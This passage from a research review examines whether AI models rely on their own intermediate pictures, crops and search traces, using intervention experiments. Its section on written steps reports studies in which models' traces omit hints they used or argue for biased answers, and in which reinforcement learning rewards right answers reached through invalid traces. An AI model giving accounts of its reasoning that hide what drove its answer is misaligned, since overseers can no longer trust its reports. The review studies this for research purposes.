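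The simplest change is to delete the drawing. If the model still answers "four", it didn't need the drawing, though it may have used it when it was there. The input picture shows the same folds and punch, so a model without the drawing can work out the two holes again. If the answer is now wrong, the drawing may have held information the model needed, or the model may have failed because it had never had to continue from a trace with a missing picture.

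Replacing the drawing with random noise keeps a picture in its usual place in the trace. But the model has probably never seen such a picture in training, so accuracy can again fall simply because the input is unfamiliar.

A contradiction is a state that looks normal but conflicts with the rest of the trace, such as a drawing with both holes on the half described as blank in the text. It shows which source the model follows when two conflict. A model that detects the conflict may discard the altered state even if it would normally rely on it.

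The most informative change is to swap in a different valid state, for example a half-open sheet with four holes, as if there had been two punches. A model that reads this drawing and carries out the last unfolding correctly will answer "eight". A confused model could give almost any number, but it has no particular reason to give that one. If *a*′ is the answer that follows from the substitute, the measure is

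redirection = P(*a*′ | substitute state) − P(*a*′ | own state)

where the second term allows for models that would have answered *a*′ anyway.

Every version of the test needs a baseline in which the experimenter reruns the problem unchanged, because a model's answers often vary from run to run. The test measures whether a state influences the answer, not whether producing the state helps. If a model draws badly and relies on its drawings, they would strongly influence its answers and make them worse.

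### Correct pictures that gave little help

*MentisOculi*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has five tasks:

- Form Board: choose the pieces that exactly fill an outline.
- Hinge Folding: rotate a chain of hinged shapes to match a silhouette.
- Paper Fold: pick the right pattern of holes from five options.
- Rush Hour: move blocking cars so that a red car can leave a car park.
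- Sliding Puzzle: restore a scrambled photograph.

Each task has five levels of difficulty, which correspond to solutions of one to five steps, and 30 puzzles at each level.

The text-only models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and the largest Qwen3-VL. The unified models were Emu3.5, which is an open model, and the image-generating versions of the two Gemini models. All of them date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The image-generating Gemini models often did worse than their text-only counterparts, and at the hardest level every model scored at or below chance.

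To find out why drawing didn't help, the researchers gave the unified models oracle images, which correctly show every intermediate state. With these images, the two Gemini models did far better than their text-only counterparts on Form Board but only rose to the text-only level on Hinge Folding and Paper Fold. On some other tasks, even the oracle images did not reliably lift them above chance.

The Paper Fold result is surprising because the oracle images show the sheet opening step by step. The last one presumably shows the finished pattern, so the model only has to find the matching option. Wrong options can differ from the right one by a single hole, so the task still requires careful comparison, but it no longer requires any folding.

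This intervention tests whether a model can use images it is given, which is slightly different from whether it uses its own states. The researchers added the oracle images to the prompt and told the model to use them, so it never continued from a picture in its own trace. Supplying the images one at a time, which is closer to how a trace unfolds, made no major difference. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which can't draw, gained much more from the same pictures than the unified models did. The pictures therefore contained usable information, and the unified models were worse at extracting it. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' planning puzzles, correct grids helped capable models most.

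The comparison between the models' own drawings and text is also incomplete, because the image version of Gemini 3 often failed to produce a usable sequence of images, even after as many as nine attempts. It failed on 40% of the puzzles at the hardest level of Paper Fold, leaving 18 puzzles, and on half to four fifths of the Hinge Folding puzzles, depending on the level. The researchers found that leaving out such cases made almost no difference to the scores.

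### Moves in the text and moves in the pictures

Rush Hour allows a more direct check, because both the written answer and the generated pictures imply a list of moves. The written answer names the cars and their directions, and a program can recover the moves in the pictures by tracking the cars from one picture to the next. If a model planned with its pictures, the two lists should usually both solve the puzzle or both fail.

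Models often didn't use the states they produced. Even on the easiest level, about half of the puzzles a model solved were solved in its text or its pictures but not both. The pictures more often had the right move on one-step puzzles, while the text did better on puzzles with two or more steps. Gemini 3's text was right nearly twice as often as Gemini 2.5's, but Gemini 3's text and pictures disagreed on a larger share of puzzles.

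Chance alone could produce the figure of one half. If text and pictures each solved two thirds of the puzzles independently, both would solve 4/9 of them and exactly one would solve another 4/9, so half of the solved puzzles would have only one correct list. At lower success rates, that share would be higher. Two written answers from the same model would also disagree sometimes, so running the text twice and counting the disagreements would show how much of the mismatch is specific to the pictures.

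The models could plan the moves. When the researchers described the car park in text, giving every car's coordinates, size and angle, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people looking at the picture. The models had trouble seeing and updating the scene, which the drawings should have helped them do.

### A trained model that fails without its pictures

Xu and colleagues got a very different result from a model trained extensively to draw its states. They fine-tuned SenseNova-U1, an open unified model, on 1.25 million examples from 250 visual tasks, such as mazes, sliding blocks and rotations. In these examples, text before each image explains the next change. The final output is also an image, which a rule-based program scores from 0 to 1. Half of the test tasks were of kinds the model had trained on, and half were of new kinds.

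They then changed the trace while the model was working.

| Change | Overall | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.820 | 0.455 |
| Intermediate text removed | 0.533 | 0.661 | 0.406 |
| Intermediate text contradicted | 0.530 | 0.670 | 0.390 |
| Intermediate images covered in noise | 0.190 | 0.307 | 0.074 |
| Intermediate images removed | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Input picture removed | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.051 |

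Contradicting the text, for example by changing "left" to "right", did no more harm than deleting it. A model that followed the altered text should have gone the wrong way and scored lower than one with no text. So the model seems to have made little use of the text's content, although deleting or altering the text still disrupted it somewhat.

The loss from removing images is far larger, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the pictures are the model's main working record. Part of this dependence comes from the task, though. In a sliding-block puzzle, each output shows the whole tray after one more move, so a model that loses the previous picture has to reconstruct every block's position before it can draw the next one. The scoring programs also check whether the rest of the scene has stayed the same, so noise carried over from an earlier picture into the final one lowers the score even if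 the model made the right move.

It is also unclear what the removal did on many of the tasks. About 70% of the 300 tasks in the full collection have only one output image, so there is no earlier generated image to remove. If the test had the same proportion and the removal did not affect those tasks, the overall score could not have fallen below about 0.34, even if every other task had gone from a perfect score to zero. The score fell to 0.099, so the removal must have affected single-image tasks too, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how. This score is close to the 0.064 that the model got without the input picture, which would make sense if the removal took away more than the intermediate states.

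The training experiments give a better idea of how much information the states carry. They compare the full version of the model with one version trained on traces with a single image each and another trained on traces with meaningless placeholder text. The experiments make the same comparison for ThinkMorph, a model based on BAGEL.

| Training traces | SenseNova-U1 | ThinkMorph |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, several images | 0.638 | 0.373 |
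| Full text, one image | 0.527 | 0.349 |
| Placeholder text, several images | 0.629 | 0.374 |

SenseNova-U1 lost 0.111 when it learned to work with one image, but 0.539 when it had learned to expect images and the researchers removed them at test time. For text, the corresponding losses were 0.009 and 0.105. In both cases, most of the loss at test time probably came from testing the model in a situation it had never trained for. The training experiments still suggest that images matter more than text, at least for SenseNova-U1. For ThinkMorph, the difference is small, at 0.024.

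The paper's introduction mentions that replacing a state can "redirect" the final answer, but the only reported interventions on intermediate images are adding noise and removing the images. Nobody swapped in a valid picture from another puzzle to check whether the model would then solve that puzzle. Zhu and colleagues did supply pictures of other mazes, but their accuracy scores don't show whether the models solved those mazes instead or solved neither.

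### Pictures that influence answers without improving them

Plausible but wrong pictures are a milder intervention than noise. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used them to test GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B on 1,200 problems, with images ranging from geometry and chemistry diagrams to computer-generated scenes and photographs. The test excluded problems that a model could usually solve from a written description of the picture.

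These models write requests, such as to circle the bus at certain coordinates, and a separate image editor carries them out and returns the marked picture. In one condition, the model writes the requests but gets nothing back. In another, the editor also receives the problem, with instructions to alter something important while keeping the result natural-looking. The model is not told about this, and it still has the original picture.

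The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models.

| Problems | Text only (%) | Requests, no pictures (%) | Pictures returned (%) | Misleading pictures returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and puzzles | 47.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| Computer-generated 3D scenes | 63.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Real-world scenes | 39.1 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.4 |

In the 3D scenes, marked pictures that were meant to be correct helped the models no more than plain text did, but misleading ones lowered scores by almost 14 points, so the models were clearly using what the editor returned. In one example, misplaced markers changed o3's count of the objects in a scene from two to five.

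GPT-5.5 solved 81% of the geometry problems with text alone, 46% when the editor returned pictures and 55% when it returned misleading ones. Requesting and receiving pictures seems to have disrupted the model's reasoning, whether or not the pictures were misleading.

The ordinary pictures were often wrong too, which makes the last two columns harder to compare. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored how well each key picture carried out the request, and the averages were only around 0.6 out of 1, while the requests scored above 0.95. When people checked 120 of the misleading pictures, only 57% met all five criteria for a valid and plausible corruption. Both faults would make the measured effect smaller than that of replacing a correct picture with a properly misleading one. In the 68 checked cases that met every criterion, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 33.8%, a difference of only six problems.

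The judge also scored *feedback uptake*, which is whether the later reasoning uses information from the returned picture. A person reading a trace to see whether the model used its drawing makes a similar judgment. In 3D scenes, misleading pictures lowered accuracy more when uptake was higher, by 3.5 points at a score of 0, 10.3 at 0.5 and 15.5 at 1. But the groups scoring 0 and 0.5 had fewer than 90 traces each, and the pattern didn't hold elsewhere. On real-world scenes with full uptake, misleading pictures raised accuracy by 0.7 points. A trace that discusses a picture in detail is therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on it.

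Nor did uptake go with accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest average uptake, 0.87, and the lowest accuracy.

Yan and colleagues also report that misleading pictures changed the answer to 33% of the problems for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-VL-32B, with the other two models in between. There is no baseline for how often answers change when a model is rerun on the same input, so it is unclear how many of these changes the pictures caused. On hard problems with open-ended answers, a model may well give two different wrong answers in two identical runs.

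### Models that crop

Two other studies intervene on a simpler intermediate picture, an enlarged part of the input that lets the model inspect a small detail.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open models that learned to crop pictures through reinforcement learning. They first replaced each crop with one from a different part of the picture and kept the text fixed. In a separate intervention, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert small mistakes into the text. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests that require finding small details in large pictures. The last two rows are for a model the researchers trained themselves.

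| Model and intervention | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, mistakes in text | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 |
| DeepEyes, wrong crops | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, mistakes in text | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| New model, mistakes in text | −17.8 | −17.8 | −16.9 |
| New model, wrong crops | −3.7 | −0.6 | −1.7 |

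Wrong crops caused no statistically significant overall changes in the two existing models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore their crops. The comparison with text is a little unfair, because a mistake in the text can come close to stating a wrong answer, whereas a wrong crop usually shows an irrelevant part of the picture.

Keeping the text fixed is a bigger problem. Suppose a model crops a sign, reads it and writes "the sign is red". If the experimenter then changes the crop but keeps the sentence, the model can still answer correctly from the sentence. The crop would then have no measured effect, even though the sentence came from it.

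Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoid this problem by returning the wrong crop each time the model requests a crop and letting it continue from there. They tested six models on five benchmarks. The table below shows the results on V\*Bench. Its last column is the share of traces that used up the allowed number of crops when the crops were wrong.

| Model | No cropping (%) | Real crops (%) | Wrong crops (%) | Reached the limit (%) |
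|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes does as well with wrong crops as with real ones even when it is free to react to them, so holding the text fixed doesn't explain the earlier result for that model. Pixel-Reasoner also lost little on V\*Bench, but it lost 15 points on a test of real-world pictures, so the claim that crops are "largely ignored" is too strong for Pixel-Reasoner in general.

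Real crops raised Mini-o3's accuracy by only 5.5 points, while wrong crops lowered it by 64, so the wrong crops did much more than withhold useful information. Mini-o3 and the Qwen models often noticed that a crop didn't show what they had asked for, requested another, and ran out of attempts before answering. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal. The repeated requests are also evidence that these models use their crops, because a model has to look at a crop to notice that it's wrong.

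The study also measures the effect of a single crop. Just before and just after the crop, the researchers make the model answer at once and read off the probability of each option. They define the gap as

*g* = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

and compare the gap after the real crop with the gap after a substitute of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture:

visual evidence gain = *g*(real crop) − *g*(substitute crop)

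The model makes the same request whether it receives the real crop or a substitute, so any effect of the request itself cancels out. With DeepEyes on V\*Bench, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a substitute, so about 87% of the apparent benefit did not depend on what the crop showed. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap rose by 0.200 after a real crop and 0.001 after a substitute, so almost all of the benefit came from the crop's content.

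Even for Qwen3-VL-8B, more than half of the crops had practically no effect. The model was already almost certain of the right answer before 64% of its crops, which left little room for improvement. When it was not yet certain, the average gain was 0.55. But in traces that ended with a wrong answer, the average gain was −0.20, so the region the model chose was, on average, more misleading than a random one.

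### Why the results conflict

In these experiments, some models do just as well when their pictures are wrong, while one can hardly function without them. Much of this difference probably depends on what else the model can look at. A crop repeats part of a picture the model already has, so ignoring it does little harm unless the detail is too small to see otherwise. A drawing of a tray after six moves shows something that appears nowhere in the input, so a model without it has to work through the six moves again. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models tested on Yan and colleagues' 3D scenes followed the misleading picture even though they still had the original.

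Training is the most obvious difference between *MentisOculi*, which prompts general models to draw, and the experiments on SenseNova-U1, which was trained on more than a million traces with images. The mental rotation model that Zha and colleagues trained also got much worse when they removed or corrupted its states. However, DeepEyes and Thyme were trained to use crops, and their performance still dropped almost not at all when the crops were wrong. Training a model to produce pictures in the middle of a trace evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use them.

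The training reward may matter more. Liu and colleagues blame rewards that only require a crop to be present. They trained their own model with an extra reward, given when a second model could answer the question from the crops alone and scaled to favour small crops. On V\*Bench, 75.9% of its traces had sufficient crops, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, and wrong crops lowered the score by 3.7 points instead of 1.6. But the drop caused by mistakes in the text also roughly doubled, from 8.2 points to 17.8. The new model depends more on both crops and text, and the crops' share of that dependence has barely changed.

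*MentisOculi* includes a small experiment that also suggests training isn't a complete answer. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 Rush Hour puzzles to produce *latent visual tokens*, which are numerical, image-like states that the model never turns into a picture. For comparison, they trained the same models on text alone. Text-only training worked at least as well at all five levels for one model and at three of five for the other. Most of the differences are small given that each level had 30 puzzles, and latent states may behave differently from drawings. Still, a model trained on correct intermediate states doesn't automatically benefit from them.

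The form of the answer could also explain much of the difference. SenseNova-U1 answers with a picture, which it can produce by editing the previous one. The unified models in *MentisOculi* have to convert their drawings into a letter or a list of moves, and interpretation errors occur in that extra step. In the drawn folding trace, the count matched the pictures better than the text did, but that is a single example from a model trained specifically on folding.

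Within each study, the models and methods are the same, but the effect of the images depends on the type of task. Oracle images helped much more with Form Board than with Rush Hour. The Form Board images show which pieces are already in the outline, so the model can almost read off the answer. In Rush Hour, it has to compare successive images and name the car that moved. Misleading images did the most harm in simple 3D scenes, where the model can answer a question about the number or colour of objects directly from the altered image.

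### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The existing studies differ in several of these respects at once. To separate the effect of training from that of answer format, an experimenter could test SenseNova-U1 before and after its training on visual tasks, with each version answering the same puzzles once with a picture and once in words. If the trained version depends on its earlier pictures only when it answers with a picture, the dependence comes mainly from image editing. If it depends on them in both formats, and the version without that training doesn't in either, training is the better explanation.

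Hiding the input picture after the first intermediate state would test whether a model fails to use its intermediate states only because the picture already contains the information it needs. If this is true of DeepEyes, its answers should start to depend on its crops once the picture is hidden. If its accuracy fell equally with real and wrong crops, it would seem unable to use them at all.

Any such test should also include a control that replaces a drawing with a new one of the same state, in slightly different colours or at another size. A fall in accuracy would then measure how much the replacement itself disrupts the model. The comparison between the two SenseNova-U1 experiments suggests that this disruption can account for most of the effect.

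Paper folding would suit the strictest test, using the versions of BAGEL that Wu and colleagues trained on drawn and written states. For the sheet folded twice and punched once, the experimenter could change the number of holes in the half-open state from two to four in the picture, in the accompanying text, in both or in neither.

| Picture shows | Text says | Answer if the model follows the picture | Answer if it follows the text |
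|---|---|---|---|
| 2 holes | 2 holes | 4 | 4 |
| 4 holes | 2 holes | 8 | 4 |
| 2 holes | 4 holes | 4 | 8 |
| 4 holes | 4 holes | 8 | 8 |

The two middle rows show whether the model's answer depends more on the drawn picture or the text. Making the same swap in a written grid would show whether written states influence the answer as much as drawn ones. No experiment has yet compared the two on the same puzzles with the same model. The last row, where both the drawn picture and the text indicate eight, tests whether the model uses the trace at all. If it still answers "four", it must be getting its answer from the input picture or from a count it made before drawing anything.

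## Correct answers from invalid traces, and states that are never written

A model can also answer correctly after producing a false state itself, without an experimenter inserting one. It may have ignored the state, the error may be irrelevant to the question, or a later step may correct the error.

### Three routes to the same answer

A sheet is folded twice and punched once, so a correct trace shows two holes after the first unfolding and four after the second. Each of these traces contains a false state but still ends in the right answer.

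| How the answer comes out right | Half open | Fully open | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error doesn't matter | 2 holes, one in the wrong place | 4 holes | 4 |
| A later step repairs it | 3 holes, then 2 after a recount | 4 holes | 4 |
| The answer comes from elsewhere | 1 hole | 2 holes | 4 |

A program that knows the rules can often distinguish these cases by working forward correctly from each state. From two holes it gets four, even if one hole is slightly misplaced, so that error was harmless. An unmirrored cube view is also harmless when the question only asks for the number of squares. From three holes the program gets six, so something must have changed later in the trace, and the recount shows what changed. From one hole it gets two, and no state in that trace leads to four.

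Repairs can be harder to spot. A model may look at the input picture again and write down a correct state without comment, or make a second mistake that cancels the first. When no written state leads to the answer, the model may have corrected the error in the last step without writing the correction down, or guessed.

The program also checks only what the trace implies. A model that knew the answer from the start could produce any of these traces, so showing that it used a state still requires an intervention.

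### Correcting false descriptions

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) give examples of right answers that follow false descriptions of a picture. They had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the sentences in each trace that describe the picture and judge whether each was true. They call the accuracy of these sentences "visual faithfulness", but it is a form of fidelity.

The researchers then had the model correct false sentences while it was still reasoning. When a detector flagged a sentence, the model rewrote it and continued the trace from the new version. The table shows the results for ThinkLite-VL, a small vision-language model trained to reason in steps, on MMVP, a test of basic visual perception.

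| Detector | False descriptions (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |

Claude and Qwen removed nearly the same share of false descriptions, yet accuracy rose with one and fell with the other. On MMVP's 300 questions, the rise was 14 questions and the fall was nine, and some of this may be chance. A stronger detector may also give the model useful hints about what to fix. Still, removing false descriptions did not reliably improve the answers, as we would expect if many of them were harmless or the model wasn't answering from them.

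### Search traces that a program can check

Claude's verdicts on these descriptions agreed only moderately with people's. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate the search algorithm A\*, so they could check every step with a program instead of relying on a judge.

The task is to find a path through a 30-by-30 maze described in text. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It always picks the open cell with the lowest

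*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. It closes that cell, adds its free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal. The trace records each operation. With the start at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), reaching the cell above the start gives `create 1 4 c1 c2`, which means one move made and at least two to go.

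The two lists are the intermediate state, and anyone can reconstruct them from the trace. A checker replays the operations and rejects the trace if it can't parse the text, if an operation is illegal (such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list), or if the final path isn't the one the search found.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A\* trace and correct path. One model learned from mazes without loops and another from grids with randomly placed walls. They tested both on five kinds of maze. Depending on the kind of maze, 2% to 8% of the loop-free model's correct answers had an invalid trace, compared with 7% to 19% of the random-wall model's.

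In a repeat run of the random-wall model, 91% to 98% of the right answers probably had valid traces. The figures given for this run are 19% to 62%, which appear to be shares of right answers and would then be a far worse result. But they follow the accuracy scores so closely that they are probably shares of all mazes, which is what the 91% to 98% range assumes.

The link between answers and traces weakened on harder problems. The group trained another model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. When it solved new mazes that need traces of that length, 88% of its traces were valid, but the share fell to 52% for solved mazes that need 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Longer traces have more chances for error, but a constant error rate per token would have lowered the share only to about 78%.

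This standard is strict because one illegal operation among hundreds makes a trace invalid. A search that enters a wall cell far from the correct path can still find that path. The published breakdown records only the first error in each trace, so it doesn't show how often the error was harmless, the model corrected it, or the model reached the right answer another way.

The loop-free model also failed in the opposite way. In about one in six of its traces with a complete, legal search, it gave a different path from the one it had just found.

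Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty on unfamiliar mazes. For the loop-free model, the rank correlation between trace length and the number of steps A\* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. Given 100 grids with no maze at all, a model trained on loop-free mazes solved only five and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

### Traces from the wrong maze

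Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces in the training data. Each maze kept its correct path but received the search trace of a different maze, with a different start and goal. A model trained on this data writes a plausible search of some other maze and then gives a path through the maze it was asked to solve.

The table shows accuracy on five kinds of maze after training on loop-free mazes. The last three columns are for Qwen3-8B, a larger pretrained language model that the group fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes with traces written in plain sentences.

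| Test mazes | From scratch, no traces (%) | Correct traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) | Pretrained, no traces (%) | Correct traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Loop-free, second method | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Loop-free, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
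| Caves with open chambers | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

For the small models, traces swapped in from other mazes worked about as well as correct ones, even though none of the traces these models produced was valid. Swapping helped the random-wall model more, raising its accuracy on random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%. This is the clearest available case of answers that don't come from the trace, because a search of one maze can't contain the path through another.

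The reason an irrelevant trace helps so much is less clear. The extra tokens may help because they let the network do more computation before it answers. A search of the wrong maze is also coherent, so learning to write one may teach the model which cells are neighbours. Training on filler text of the same length would separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues found that training SenseNova-U1, which draws its answers, on placeholder text barely reduced its performance.

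When only some of the traces came from other mazes, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A mixed training set gives the model conflicting evidence about whether the trace relates to the maze.

The pretrained model's results are quite different, although the researchers describe them as largely consistent with the rest. Swapped traces gave no advantage over training on answers alone, and correct traces did best on four of the five kinds of maze. On the three loop-free kinds, every right answer from the model trained on correct traces came with a valid trace. The share fell to 34% in caves and 7% among random walls. As the researchers note, the model may have seen mazes before, which would explain why it needed no traces to solve the familiar ones.

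The result about swapped traces may apply only to small models trained from scratch. These traces also differ from ordinary reasoning because they follow one fixed algorithm in a rigid format. The weaker finding, that right answers can follow invalid traces, holds for both models, at least on unfamiliar mazes.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning on checked answers may not improve the traces, because the reward depends only on the final path. Valmeekam and colleagues gave their models 10,000 new mazes, with 16 attempts at each. Training made the successful attempts more likely, whether or not their traces were valid.

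Accuracy rose for every model, but the effect on the traces varied. The loop-free model's traces became slightly more reliable. The random-wall model solved 68% of problems, up from 45%, averaged over the five kinds of maze. Right answers with valid traces fell from 39% to 32% of all problems, while right answers with invalid traces rose from 6% to 36%. The loop-free model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy on familiar mazes but produced no valid traces.

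The malformed grids that Wu and colleagues found after reinforcement learning fit this pattern, since their reward didn't penalize broken grids that didn't lead to a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues don't report how often such grids appeared.

A format check would catch broken grids, but it would miss most of what went wrong in the random-wall model. During reinforcement learning, that model's unreadable traces fell from 31% to 22%. Traces whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, which breaks the rules of the search but not the format, rose from 18% to 40%.

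### Are written steps an account of the computation?

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop calling such text "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that it improves answers, and their argument doesn't cover tool calls or summaries written afterwards. They object to treating the raw text as an account of how the model reached its answer. They think this gives users false confidence and leads researchers to study the wrong things, such as whether a model that writes "aha" has had an insight.

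The maze experiments support part of this argument by showing that a trace can improve answers without being about the problem, so better answers don't prove that a model follows its trace. But the content of a swapped trace doesn't help solve the maze, so a model trained on swapped traces would probably learn to ignore it. A model trained on correct traces might still rely on their content. To test that, an experimenter could insert a valid search that reaches the goal by a different route and check whether the model answers with that route.

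In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut text traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct option was always A. The models then favoured A on new questions, and their explanations justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

Later tests found similar gaps in models trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in the questions and looked at cases where the models used them. The rate at which models disclosed this in their traces was often below a fifth. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found the problem without planted hints. Some models answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time.

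Tests with hints mainly detect causes that the trace omits, and a trace can omit a cause even when every state in it is true. Inserting a mistake into the trace is closer to changing an intermediate state, especially if the mistake implies a particular wrong answer.

### Better steps usually accompany right answers

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (April 2026) provides evidence against a complete disconnect between the quality of a trace and the correctness of its answer. The study uses 283 graduate-level problems, mostly in engineering and physics. Experts wrote one or more reference solutions for each problem, and a solution has about four text steps and three image steps on average. A program matches the model's steps to a reference, and a judge model checks whether the trace covers the key points. The two results are combined into a score out of 100. If a problem has several references,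 the trace gets its highest score among them.

| Model | Step score, right answers | Step score, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 81.4 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with an image generator | 78.4 | 68.8 |
| BAGEL | 65.8 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.9 | 35.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores low partly because it can't generate images, so it gets no points for image steps. BAGEL's average for correct answers is a rough estimate because it solved only about 13 of the 269 problems with text answers.

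The scores measure similarity to a reference solution, which isn't quite the same as whether the steps are correct. A trace that reaches the right answer presumably matches the end of the reference, which raises its score even if the earlier steps are wrong. Easy problems may also produce better steps and more right answers. Even so, the gap appears in all of these models, and three experts' ratings broadly followed the automatic scores.

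A relationship like this can hold despite many individual mismatches, as in the mental rotation experiment by Zha and colleagues. The counts below are derived from their percentages for one set of 400 puzzles, which used new three-dimensional shapes made of familiar numbers of cubes. A state "matched" if it was closer to the correct state than to any other candidate.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
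|---|---|---|
| State matched | 77 | 6 |
| State did not match | 188 | 129 |

When the state matched, the model was right 93% of the time, compared with 59% when it didn't. The φ coefficient measures this association on a scale from −1 to 1:

φ = (77 × 129 − 6 × 188) / √(83 × 317 × 265 × 135) ≈ 0.29

The accuracy of a state is clearly related to the accuracy of the answer, but 188 of the 265 right answers (71%) followed a state that failed the test. A high average step score also doesn't show whether the states in a particular trace are true.

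An experimenter could reduce the influence of difficulty by running each problem many times and comparing its right and wrong attempts. If the right attempts still had better states, the difference could not be due to easier problems. Gu and colleagues already collected eight traces per problem, so they could make this comparison without new data.

### Positions that the trace leaves out

The answer can also come from states that the model tracks without writing them. Earlier work, which Wu and colleagues cite, found board positions in the activations of language models that nobody had trained to report them. Wu and colleagues looked for something similar in BAGEL on five-by-five mazes, in four steps:

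1. They fine-tuned BAGEL on the traces with masked coordinates, in which a sentence might describe moving left "until I reach" a hidden position.
2. They recorded the network's activations at each mask token, layer by layer.
3. For each layer, they trained a probe on 80% of the data. It had to predict the hidden row and column from the activations, choosing among five options for each.
4. They tested the probes on the remaining 20% and averaged the accuracy for rows and columns.

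They did this with three sets of weights. The first set was random, as a control, because a powerful probe might work out the position by itself. With these weights, the probes did no better than chance (20%). With BAGEL's pretrained weights, accuracy was well above chance. It rose from the lower layers to the middle ones and fell towards the end, where the network is probably mainly predicting the next word. After fine-tuning on masked traces, accuracy was nearly perfect.

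Wu and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning did not provide the hidden coordinates as targets. But the final answer to a maze problem is a list of coordinates, so the model presumably had to learn where the path went. The surrounding text also names directions, which narrows the possible positions.

The result could explain why written positions didn't help on mazes, since BAGEL seems able to recover them on its own. The researchers call this analysis preliminary.

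A probe can learn to read information from a model's activations, such as the position, even if the rest of the network never uses it. For example, Zhan and colleagues' block-counting probe was right far more often than the model itself. To test whether the model uses the position, an experimenter would have to change the activations so that they encode a neighbouring cell, then check whether the model continues from that cell.

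The maze probes also don't show what happens when a written state is wrong, because these traces contain no written positions. A useful next step would be to train probes on the folding models and apply them to traces with false grids. If the activations still encoded the correct holes, the model could be using that information to answer instead of the written grid.

### States that only the network can read

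Some recent models are designed to keep their visual states inside the network. Instead of drawing an image, they produce *internal visual tokens*, like the latent tokens in the Rush Hour training experiment. Later steps can use these tokens, but people can't look at them. Skipping the drawing saves computation because the model doesn't have to redraw a background that hasn't changed.

Zha and colleagues' mental rotation model produces 361 such tokens for each state. On familiar two-dimensional shapes, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. Replacing the tokens with random ones lowered its accuracy to 23.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and replacing them with zeros lowered it to 14%. A version trained on text alone scored 48.3%, so some of the loss probably came from disrupting the model rather than from removing the information in the tokens.

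Other models with internal visual tokens seem to depend on them less. Zha and colleagues cite work by Viveiros and colleagues (2026) in which removing or corrupting the tokens often had little effect. One proposed reason is that the training text repeated what the tokens were supposed to contain, so the models did not need them.

In a separate experiment, Zha and colleagues had their model produce pixels instead. It scored 47.3%, about the same as with text alone, and replacing its pictures with blank white ones made no real difference. The states that did affect the answers were ones a person couldn't read. This isn't a general rule, because the researchers produced the pixels with a simple add-on and the same amount of training, and better pictures might have been more useful.

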